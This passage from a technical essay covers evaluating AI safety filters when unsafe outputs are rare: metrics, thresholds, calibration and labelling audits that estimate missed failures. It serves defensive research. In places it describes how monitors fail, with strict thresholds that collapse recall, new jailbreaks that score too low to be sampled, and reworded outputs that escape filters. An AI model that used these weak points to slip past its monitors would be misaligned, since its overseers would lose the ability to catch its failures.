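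AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is usually calculated by ranking outputs from highest to lowest score and averaging the precision at each unsafe output. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe cases, which is 0.0001 here and 0.5 on a balanced test set, so AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. It also doesn't show that detector B, though useless for blocking outputs, could serve as a low-compute first stage that passes 6% of traffic, including every failure, to a stricter check.

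F1 combines precision P and recall R at one threshold, as 2PR/(P + R). It depends heavily on the base rate. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 when half the test cases are unsafe and 0.018 in the running example. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which seldom matches the relative importance of false positives and false negatives.

Some alternatives don't help much. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe cases passed, is 94.5% for the same filter at any base rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can hide a prohibitive number of false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the counts of true and false positives and negatives, can become unstable under extreme imbalance,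 according to *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026).

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful for a filter, since it measures how many failures the filter catches for a given amount of disruption to users. It doesn't show what share of flags are correct. Precision at a stated base rate does, but it ignores misses, so a filter that flags only one output, and does so correctly, scores 100%. Developers should therefore report both. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) caps the share of flags that are false and measures recall under that cap. This suits reviewers who will stop trusting the flags if too many are wrong, provided the developer calculates that share at the base rate in actual use.

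### The dispute over AUPRC

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the best-known argument for precision-recall curves. It gives an example with two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has an accuracy of 60% on both sets, but its precision falls from 60% on the first to 33% on the second. An ROC curve doesn't show this difference because neither of its axes depends on the class ratio. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people who see a low false positive rate assume that most flags are right, and so overrate the classifier.

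*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) reports a large gap between AUROC and AUPRC. Luo and Gowda sampled several responses to each request from language models with stronger and weaker safety training, and used a logistic regression on word frequencies to detect successful jailbreaks. On responses from Gemma, where about 2% of cases were positive, the detector had an AUROC of 0.670 and an AUPRC of 0.051. It looks moderately useful by AUROC, but the low AUPRC means that most of its flags would be wrong.

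However, the AUPRC should also be compared with chance, which is about 0.02 here. On responses from distilgpt2, a weaker model with 16 successful jailbreaks instead of 4, AUROC was 0.702 and AUPRC was 0.180. That AUPRC is 3.5 times as high, but positives were also four times as common if the two test sets were the same size. Luo and Gowda conclude that detection gets harder as models become safer, but most of the fall in AUPRC probably comes from the lower base rate rather than worse ranking.

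The Gemma result is also very uncertain. With four positives among roughly 200 cases, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.15, so the detector may be no better than chance. Moving one of the four positives to the top of the ranking would raise AUPRC to at least 0.25. The labels came from heuristic rules instead of people, which adds to the uncertainty.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen unsafe case, q(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and F(t) the share of all cases that score above t. They show that

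AUROC = 1 − E[q(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[q(t)/F(t)].

Apart from the base rate π, the only difference is the division by F(t). F(t) is tiny at high thresholds, so false positives there reduce AUPRC far more than false positives at lower thresholds.

Their second theorem concerns a ranking mistake in which an unsafe case sits directly below a safe one. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. In the running example, moving an unsafe output from second place to first adds 0.005 to AUPRC. Moving another from place 10,090 to 10,089, behind 90 other unsafe outputs, adds about 0.000000009, which is over 500,000 times less. Each correction adds 0.00000001 to AUROC.

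Choosing a predictor by AUPRC can be a problem when failures are more common in some groups than in others. McDermott and colleagues prove that if positives are rare enough in one group and its scores are calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost always be in the other group. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUPRC. The 5% group benefited much more, and in the more realistic version the AUROC of the 1% group fell. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar rates, and the effect was clearer when the rates differed more. For a safety filter, the groups could be conversations about relationships, where failures might be fairly common, and conversations about chemistry, where they are very rare but much more serious. Choosing by AUPRC could then favour detecting the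 less serious failures.

McDermott and colleagues also looked for the source of the claim. They found 424 papers that make it, of which 167 cite nothing in support. Another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and also when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, because the threshold will then be low. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. I agree that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC, but their advice on harmful misses doesn't suit safety filters. A filter's misses may be very harmful, yet with millions of safe outputs its threshold still has to be high enough to keep the false positive rate around 1% or lower, and AUROC barely reflects performance in that range. Recall at that false positive rate seems a better basis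 for choosing a filter than AUROC or AUPRC.

AUROC is easier to justify when testing simulated agents, because the share of positives can simply reflect the test design. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors that monitor an agent for signs that its environment has changed. Since a change lasts for the rest of the run, about 67% of the time steps come after it, and an uninformative detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.67. The benchmark matches cases by time to lower this baseline to 0.5, and uses AUROC as its main measure. The two measures can still rank detectors differently. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence has a higher AUROC than one based on cumulative sums (0.539 to 0.495) but a lower AUPRC (0.530 to 0.556). All four values are close to chance, so neither ranking means much.

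AUPRC also depends on how the software joins the points on the precision-recall curve, and Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against using straight lines. Suppose a detector ranks 50 of the 100 unsafe outputs first and gives everything else the same score. A straight line from the point where it has flagged those 50 to the end of the curve gives an AUPRC of about 0.75. The correct value is about 0.50, because precision drops sharply as soon as the threshold reaches the tied scores. This matters most for detectors that give many outputs identical scores, as language models often do.

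### How reasoning can ruin recall at a strict threshold

*Reasoning's Razor* shows that a good average result can be badly misleading. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe, then tested the same model with and without written reasoning before the verdict on nine collections of prompts and responses. The score was the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as its final answer, with a default threshold of 0.5.

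With reasoning, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe cases on average at the default threshold, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a threshold strict enough for a 1% false positive rate, recall dropped to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. In the running example, the default threshold with reasoning would catch 77 failures and raise about 153,000 false alarms. The stricter threshold would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 14 failures with reasoning or 40 without.

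Results on some individual datasets were even worse than the averages. On XSTest, a collection of responses that includes many harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions, recall with reasoning was 97.4% at the default threshold and 0.0% at a false positive rate of 1%. On HarmBench, it was 89.0% at the default threshold, 0.0% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.4% at a false positive rate of 5%.

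The study traces this to overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of misclassified cases. When the researchers stopped the reasoning after each word and asked for a verdict, one harmless input's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The probability also rose on average across the false positives.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate falls when reasoning moves safe cases above unsafe ones at the top of the ranking. To hold the false positive rate at 1%, the threshold must lie above 99% of the safe cases. When more than 1% of them score close to 1, the threshold must be close to 1 too, and most of the unsafe cases fall below it. If reasoning made every score more extreme but kept the order, the developer could move the threshold and flag exactly the same cases.

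One remedy is to average the scores from the two modes with equal weight. A safe case then needs a high score in both modes to rank near the top. *Reasoning's Razor* tested this on hallucination detection, where the model decides whether source documents support an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average, all at a false positive rate of 1%. Reasoning helped here, probably because its default false positive rate was already only 2.4%. On the other hallucination datasets, the average roughly matched or beat the better mode. The study doesn't show that averaging works for safety classification, and averaging requires running the model twice.

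For safety classification, the researchers instead told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false positive rate. The model still did better without reasoning, but the gap was smaller.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly. Across the safety datasets, QwQ-32B's average recall without reasoning was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with word probabilities. The two scores ranked cases similarly overall, but stated confidence takes few distinct values. If 2% of safe cases receive the highest stated value, any threshold that flags a case has a false positive rate of at least 2%, so recall at a 1% limit is zero.

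### Converting a benchmark score to the base rate in use

A test set nearly always contains a larger share of unsafe cases than real traffic does. To convert its results, the developer needs recall r and the false positive rate q. If a paper gives only recall and precision P, with a share π′ of unsafe cases, then

q = rπ′(1 − P) / (P(1 − π′)).

Bayes' rule then gives the precision at any other base rate. AUPRC doesn't allow this conversion because one number cannot recover the whole curve.

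Converting results to a lower base rate can reverse a ranking. On *PreAct-Bench*'s data, half of which is unsafe, Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 versus 0.815). At the benchmark's assumed base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B's precision was only 35%, while GPT-5.4's was 100% because it raised no false alarms.

Even 8% is a high base rate for unsafe outputs. It is the share of user queries that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges isn't the rate at which models misbehave. At that base rate, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a precision of 89% and a recall of 73%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.8%. If one plan in 10,000 were unethical, its precision would be about 1%. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision, but at one in 10,000 that could also be as low as 1%. If half of the benchmark's 1,000 plans are ethical, finding no false alarms among those 500 is compatible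 with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

Chu and colleagues report enough detail on TWGuard, their classifier for Taiwanese prompts, to estimate the uncertainty in such a conversion. The version trained on the natural class ratio had a precision of 99.2% on a test set that was 20% unsafe, which becomes about 5% in the running example. The 5% figure is based on a false positive rate of 0.19%, from one false alarm among 532 safe prompts. The exact 95% confidence interval for this rate is 0.005% to 1.04%. The table shows the results of applying these rates and the measured recall of 94.0% to a million prompts, of which 100 are unsafe.

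| False positive rate | False alarms | Unsafe prompts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, 0.005% | 48 | 94 | 66% |
| Measured, 0.19% | 1,880 | 94 | 5% |
| Upper limit, 1.04% | 10,400 | 94 | 0.9% |

The test therefore can't show whether most of a filter's flags are right or more than 99% of them are wrong. Uncertainty about recall hardly affects this range.

A developer with access to real traffic can narrow the range with little effort. The filter flags a share of traffic equal to q(1 − π) + rπ, so when unsafe outputs are very rare, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the flagged share. If the filter flags 300 of a million outputs, its false positive rate is at most about 0.03%, which the developer can work out without labeling any outputs. The developer can then read the 300 flagged outputs to measure precision. Recall is much harder to measure because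 it depends on how many unsafe outputs the filter missed.

### A threshold from costs or from review capacity

Suppose an output has a probability p of being unsafe. Write C_FP for the cost of flagging a safe output and C_FN for the cost of missing an unsafe one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

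pC_FN > (1 − p)C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should block any output whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should block even outputs that are 99.8% likely to be safe.

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated probabilities. If the scores near the threshold are ten times too high, the effect is about the same as overstating the harm from a miss tenfold. A developer could easily make a far larger error by training the predictor on equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs and applying the 0.1% threshold to its uncorrected scores. The filter would then flag every output with more than a one in ten million chance of being unsafe.

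The same costs show whether a filter is worth using at all. In Hu's *Safety-Flag*, the cost per item is (1 − π)q + πλ(1 − r), where λ is C_FN/C_FP. A filter that flags nothing costs πλ, so a real filter beats it only if

λ > q(1 − π) / (rπ).

In the running example, where one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is better than no filter only if a miss counts over 111 times as much as a false alarm. Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it flags only 9.8% of benign items. But it also misses 54.1% of harmful ones, and in the running example it would be worse than no filter unless a miss counted over 2,100 times as much as a false alarm.

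The consequences of errors are hard to quantify, particularly for harms such as help with a weapon. Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers and can instead set the threshold by how many outputs those reviewers can read. If they can read 500 of every million outputs, the threshold is the 500th-highest score in each million. This works even if the scores are miscalibrated, as long as they rank the outputs well.

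A capacity threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous the unread outputs are. If attacks suddenly increase, the 500 places fill up with higher-scoring outputs, the threshold rises, and more failures get through while the workload looks normal. A threshold based on the harm of a miss relative to the burden of a review would stay where it is, and the workload would grow. Calibrated scores can show whether the capacity is sensible. If the 500th output has a 2% chance of being unsafe, stopping there makes sense only if a miss is no more than about 50 times as bad as having to do one more review.

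*VAE-Inf* (2026), a study of classification with rare positives, sets the number of flags by the class ratio. On credit-card data where 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, it flags the top 0.17% of scores. The number of flags then equals the number of frauds, so precision and recall are equal. This makes methods easier to compare, but the number of flags doesn't depend on costs or on how many cases staff can review. In the running example, it would flag 100 outputs, although reviewers have room for 500.

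A developer who can allow, review or block needs two thresholds. Let C_R be the cost of a review, and assume that reviewers are always right. Allowing an output has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when p < C_R/C_FN, and blocking has a lower expected cost than reviewing when 1 − p < C_R/C_FP. If a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the system should allow outputs with p below 0.01%, block those above 90%, and send the rest to reviewers. That middle group may be far larger than the reviewers can handle, in which case the lower threshold has to rise.

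Hu tested a related policy of sending people the half of the items with the least confident verdicts. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% overall to 8.4% on the remaining items. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong, presumably because it was confident about many of the harmful items it missed.

### Checking calibration among the highest scores

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Hu calculated ECE for models' confidence in their own verdicts on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.126 and 0.368.

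Temperature scaling reduced these errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It divides the log-odds of every score by one number T, fitted on held-out data, and a T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The method doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at the default threshold. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a drop in the base rate from 50% on the benchmark to 0.01%. That correction also requires adding a constant to the log-odds.

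A low ECE is weak evidence that a filter works. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors in Hu's comparison and by far the highest miss rate. When failures are rare, ECE is almost meaningless, since a predictor that gives every output in the running example the same score of 0.0001 has an ECE of zero. The filter described earlier, which scored 10,089 outputs at 0.9 when only 90 of them were unsafe, would have an ECE of only 0.009 if it were perfectly calibrated on all other outputs, because the flagged outputs are 1% of the total.

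Hu also reports calibration error separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, which clearly shows that the model flags nearly everything. But these separate errors don't test calibration in the ordinary sense, because the predictor that scores everything at 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated overall, yet its error on unsafe outputs alone would be close to 1.

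Changing the bins doesn't solve the problem if there are only ten of them. With bins of equal width, nearly all outputs land in the lowest. With bins of equal size, the top one contains 100,000 outputs and mixes the few dangerous scores with a mass of harmless ones. A more informative check uses narrow bands at the top of the ranking:

1. Rank a period's outputs by score and separate the top 100, the next 900 and the next 9,000.
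2. Have people label every output in the top band and a random sample from each of the others.
3. Add up the predicted probabilities of the labelled outputs in each band. The total is the number that should be unsafe.
4. Compare this with the number that people found, using a confidence interval for the observed share.

Suppose the average prediction for the 100 highest-scoring outputs is 50%, and reviewers find that 30 are unsafe. The 95% interval for the true share is about 21% to 40%, so the predictions are too high. For the next 900 outputs, the average prediction is 4%, and reviewers find 5 unsafe outputs in a sample of 200. The interval is 0.8% to 5.7%, which is compatible with the prediction but also with a true share of 1%. If the average prediction for the next 9,000 is 0.1%, a sample of 200 should contain 0.2 unsafe outputs, so finding none wouldn't show whether the prediction is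 accurate.

If the top scores are wrong, the developer can refit the log-odds with a slope and a constant, weighting each sampled output by the inverse of its chance of selection. The developer then has to check the new scores on labels that were not used in the fit. A more flexible correction would need more unsafe outputs than these bands usually contain.

To estimate the true share of unsafe outputs in a band of predicted probabilities to within a factor of two, a team needs about a dozen unsafe outputs from that band. That means labelling about 120 outputs where the predicted probability is 10%, and about 12,000 where it is 0.1%. A threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms gets lower as misses get worse, so the scores around it take more labels to check. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%, and few teams will be able to confirm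 that it is where they intended. They may do better to choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate or review load, which they can measure, and treat the harm-based threshold as a rough guide.

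## Measuring missed failures with a limited labelling budget

Precision is easy to measure because reviewers only need to read flagged outputs. In the running example, the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,089 of a million outputs. Reviewers could label all of them and find the 90 unsafe ones. If they labelled a random 1,000 instead, they would find about nine, giving a 95% confidence interval for precision of 0.4% to 1.7%.

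The 10 unsafe outputs that the filter missed are among the 989,911 it didn't flag. Recall is hard to measure because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would include one of these misses only about 1% of the time.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on flagged outputs cannot replace this search. The paper is about legal discovery and research reviews, where software picks the documents that people will read, but the argument applies to any filter. Two logs can have identical flagged outputs even if every unflagged output is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. A method that uses only the flagged labels gets the same data from both logs, so it sets the same upper limit on misses for both. To be valid for the second log, that limit has to allow for every unflagged output being unsafe. The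 filter's scores and any amount of unlabelled data don't help, because they can also be the same in both logs.

The labelling effort this search requires also matters to regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" here should mean precision and recall, because low precision interferes with users' freedom of expression and low recall leaves discriminatory content online. They show the problem with literal accuracy using 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. A ten-keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They also note that an excessive reporting burden would interfere with a platform's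 right to conduct business, so the number of labels is partly a legal question.

### The exact interval and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers label n randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find k misses. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives an upper limit on the share p of unflagged outputs that are unsafe. The limit is the largest p for which

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) ≥ α,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of misses in a random sample of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The limit is "exact" because it holds with at least 95% confidence at any sample size. A normal approximation would give an interval of zero width when k is 0, which is absurd.

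With no misses, the probability on the left is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the limit about 3/n. This is the rule of three. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one miss and 6.3/n with two. (These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit with no misses is about 3.7/n.)

If reviewers label 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no misses, up to 0.1% of the pool could still be unsafe, or about 990 outputs. The filter caught 90, so the audit shows only that recall is at least 90/(90 + 990), or about 8%. The table shows how many labels it takes to establish a higher minimum. The last column gives the chance that the sample contains none of the 10 real misses.

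| Guaranteed recall | Most misses allowed | Labels needed, with no miss found | Chance of finding no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 990 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 50% | 90 | 33,000 | 71% |
| 80% | 22 | 135,000 | 23% |

The binomial formula slightly overestimates the number of labels needed when reviewers never draw the same output twice. The exact calculation for a finite log reduces the last row to about 121,000 labels, which is still over a tenth of the log. An audit of 33,000 labels that finds one miss guarantees only that recall is at least 39%, although the true recall is 90%.

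These guarantees assume that reviewers have labelled every flagged output. If they have only sampled them, they need a lower limit L on the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, as well as the upper limit U on the share of unflagged ones. With N₁ flagged and N₀ unflagged outputs,

recall ≥ N₁L / (N₁L + N₀U).

Each limit needs 97.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence overall. If reviewers find nine unsafe outputs among 1,000 flagged ones and none among 33,000 unflagged ones, the guaranteed minimum recall is then 27% instead of 50%. It's probably worth reviewing the other 9,089 flagged outputs.

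Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example needs far fewer labels. A filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 300 of the rejected sentences and find none relevant, then label 500 of the selected ones and find 100 relevant. These 800 labels guarantee a recall of about 85%. So few are enough because relevant sentences make up at least 5% of the corpus, whereas unsafe outputs in the running example are 500 times rarer.

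A cleverer choice of outputs to label can only improve the guarantee so much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits meant to guarantee fewer than m misses. Write δ for the highest acceptable chance of a false guarantee, and β for the chance that the audit gives no guarantee even though there are no misses. When there are in fact no misses, any valid audit must label an average of at least

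(1 − β − δ) N₀/m

unflagged outputs. Simple random sampling needs about ln(1/δ) N₀/m. With β and δ both at 5%, that is only 3.3 times the minimum, so no method could cut the 33,000 labels below about 10,000. This holds even for audits that choose each output in light of the labels so far. The reason is that the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are, including among the outputs the predictor scored as safest.

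### Labelling riskier score bands more heavily

An estimate of recall is less demanding than a guarantee, and the predictor's scores can make it much more precise. Stratified sampling uses them as follows:

1. Divide the unflagged outputs into bands by score. Band h contains N_h outputs.
2. Decide how many outputs n_h to label in each band, and choose them at random within the band.
3. Count the misses k_h found in each band and scale them up. The estimated number of misses is M̂ = Σ N_h k_h/n_h.
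4. Estimate recall as T/(T + M̂), where T is the number of unsafe outputs the filter caught.

M̂ is correct on average even if the scores are poor, because people decide which outputs are unsafe. If p_h is the share of band h that is unsafe, the variance of M̂ is approximately

Σ (N_h²/n_h) p_h(1 − p_h)(1 − n_h/N_h).

For a fixed total number of labels, this is lowest when n_h is proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)). Larger bands get more labels, and so do bands where misses are more common.

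Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compared this optimal allocation with an equal split and with a split proportional to band size. Stratification cut the variance of their accuracy estimates by over 65% in several cases. When misses are rare, however, a proportional split gives almost the same variance as simple random sampling, because it labels every band at the same rate. The gain comes from labelling the riskier bands at a higher rate.

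Suppose the 10 misses in the running example fall into three bands, and the team can afford 30,000 labels.

| Score band | Outputs | Misses | Labels, proportional | Labels, optimal | Misses represented by each one found (optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,911 | 6 | 300 | 4,300 | 2.3 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3 | 2,700 | 9,100 | 9.9 |
| Lowest | 890,000 | 1 | 27,000 | 16,600 | 54 |

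With the optimal allocation, M̂ has a standard error of 9.3 misses, or about 8 percentage points of recall. With simple random sampling, the standard error is 17.9 misses, or about 16 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 102,000 labels to match the optimal allocation's precision. The optimal sample would also contain about three misses on average for the team to study, whereas a random sample would usually contain none.

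The optimal allocation depends on the miss rates, which the team doesn't know. Kumar and Raj suggest labelling a pilot sample of a few outputs from each band, then using the results to divide up the remaining labels. But a band with no errors in the pilot appears to have zero variance, so it would get no more labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable comment to each band's pilot results.

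That fix works less well when misses are extremely rare. A pilot of 100 labels per band would probably find no misses in any of the three bands above. All three would then have the same estimated miss rate, so labels would be allocated in proportion to band size, which brings almost no gain. Using the predictor's calibrated scores to set the allocation seems better, provided every band gets some labels.

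Wei and colleagues tested stratification on the comments that their keyword filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best combinations of bands and allocation needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They then labelled 400 comments in each of six Reddit communities to study personal attacks. They estimated that stratification would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to measure the share of attacks among visible comments to within 20%. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These recall figures are upper limits because they were calculated as if every comment that moderators removed were a personal attack.

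But their confidence intervals for Reddit look much too narrow. An estimated 1.5% of the visible comments in the legal advice forum were attacks, which is six of the 400. The published interval is 1.25% to 1.75%, but the exact interval for six out of 400 in a simple random sample is about 0.6% to 3.2%. Stratification might narrow this a little, but not nearly to the published width. They themselves estimate that measuring the rate to within 20% would take 5,027 stratified labels. With the wider interval, recall in that forum could be between about 70% and 93%, rather than the published 81% to 86%.

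Random sampling also needs many more labels as misses become rarer. Wei and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels. In the running example, one in 99,000 of the 989,911 unflagged outputs is a miss, so the team would have to label about 900,000 of them for the same precision.

### Giving each output its own chance of selection

Importance sampling extends this from bands to individual outputs. Each unflagged output i gets its own probability aᵢ of entering the audit, and each miss that reviewers find counts as 1/aᵢ misses. If the selections are independent, the variance of the estimated total is

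Σ (1/aᵢ − 1),

where the sum runs over all the real misses, whether or not the audit finds them. Safe outputs add nothing to the variance because they count as zero misses either way. As with the simulated agents earlier, the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the chance that the output is unsafe.

In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) developed a version for image classifiers whose target category makes up about 0.1% of the data or less. They estimate a family of measures that includes F1 and recall. For recall, they select outputs for labelling with probability proportional to R√p if unflagged and (1 − R)√p if flagged, where R is the recall and p is the chance that the output is unsafe. At 90% recall, an unflagged output is therefore nine times as likely to be labelled as a flagged one with the same p.

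Neither R nor p is known at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them and labelling more images. It first labels 10 images, chosen using the classifier's scores and decisions. After each batch, it fits a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies, updates the selection probabilities, and doubles the batch size.

On about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, the method estimated F1 with a mean squared error below 0.01 using fewer than 100 labels per category. It matched the accuracy of competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels. Poms and colleagues also found that F1 scores for rare categories had a standard deviation of about 0.055 when measured on 50,000 random images, so even a large random test set can be unreliable. Labels chosen for one classifier worked fairly well for two others, with at most double the mean squared error, so a team may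 get some use from old audit labels when it updates its predictor.

The method is risky in a safety audit because, to save labels, it samples only from the highest-scoring images at first and gradually widens the range. In the running example, with 10,089 flagged outputs, it would have labelled 310 outputs after five rounds, and about 818,000 of the million would still have had no chance of selection. The estimate would omit any misses among them. Poms and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it because the variance falls by much more. That is reasonable for comparing image classifiers, but a safety team is looking for the misses that the estimate omits.

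The other problem is the method's estimate of its own variance. For recall, leaving out a small-sample correction, it is

Σ wᵢ²(cᵢ − R̂)² / (Σ wᵢ)²,

where the sums run over the unsafe cases found, wᵢ is the weight of each one, and cᵢ is 1 if the filter flagged it and 0 if not. If the audit finds no misses, every cᵢ is 1 and so is R̂, which makes the estimated variance zero. The audit would then report perfect recall with no uncertainty. Poms and colleagues tested their variance estimate on F1, where false alarms also count, so they may not have run into this. A team that finds no misses should use the exact interval instead.

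Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches. They divide the cases into bands, give each band labels in proportion to its size, and favour the riskier cases within each band. A band's error rate is estimated as

(1/n_h) Σ zᵢ uᵢ/sᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got case i wrong, uᵢ is the probability of drawing it uniformly from the band, and sᵢ is the probability actually used. The overall estimate weights each band by its share of the cases. The table shows how many times lower each method's mean squared error was than that of random sampling.

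| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary business data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary business data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On the proprietary data, 500 labels chosen by the combined method were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. The method helped most when one of its components did badly, as importance sampling did on the breast cancer data. But on a smaller set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combined method with 80 labels (3.44 against 2.20), and a version that updates its sampling as labels arrive did better on MNIST. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method beats plain stratified sampling only if favouring riskier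 cases reduces the variance on average across the bands.

They also measure the overall error rate, which, like accuracy, is almost no guide to recall when unsafe outputs are rare. A team can audit recall with this method by applying it only to unflagged outputs, where every error is a miss.

### Unsafe outputs with very low scores

All of these methods work best when most misses have fairly high scores. A miss with a selection probability of one in 1,000 adds 999 to the variance, while a miss with a probability of one half adds 1. A predictor that gives very low scores to some unsafe outputs is therefore the hardest to audit.

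Suppose the running example's filter also misses 100 outputs from a new jailbreak, all in the lowest band. True recall is now 45%. The team trusts the scores, so it labels only 1,000 of the 890,000 outputs in that band. The sample has an 89% chance of containing none of the 100, in which case the team would estimate recall at about 91% from the other two bands. If the sample does contain one, it counts as 890 misses and estimated recall drops to about 9%, so no single audit is likely to give an estimate near 45%.

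With 16,600 labels in the lowest band, as in the earlier allocation, the chance of finding none of the new failures falls to 15%. A typical audit would find about two, each counting as 54 misses, and estimate recall at a little over 40%. A team therefore needs to keep labelling a substantial random sample from the lowest band, even when all previous audits found nothing there. Capping a failure's huge weight or dropping it as an outlier would discard the only evidence of the new failures.

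The random sample from the lowest band also largely determines what the audit can guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stratified guarantee that adds up exact upper limits on the misses in each band, with the 5% chance of error divided among the bands. If the team uses the optimal allocation of 30,000 labels and finds no misses, the limits add up to about 270 misses, which guarantees a recall of at least 25%. With 30,000 simple random labels and no misses, the limit is about 99 misses, which guarantees a recall of at least 48%. The allocation that gives the best estimate gives a weaker guarantee because it labels the lowest band at a lower rate. A team should decide whether it needs the best estimate or the stronger guarantee before dividing up the labels.

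It can also help to divide the lowest band by something other than the predictor's score, such as topic, language or the verdict of a separately trained judge. The judge may flag some failures that the predictor missed. The team can then label a larger share of the flagged outputs while still sampling the rest.

A stress test can supplement the audit by checking whether reworded versions of unsafe outputs escape the filter. If none of 300 unsafe outputs has a reworded version that escapes, the share of unsafe outputs with such a version is at most 1.2% with 97.5% confidence. This bound applies only to the rewording method the team chose beforehand, and it assumes that the 300 were drawn at random from all unsafe outputs. Drawing them only from outputs the filter has already caught would not work, because those are probably easier to catch than the ones it missed.

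### Mistakes in the audit's labels

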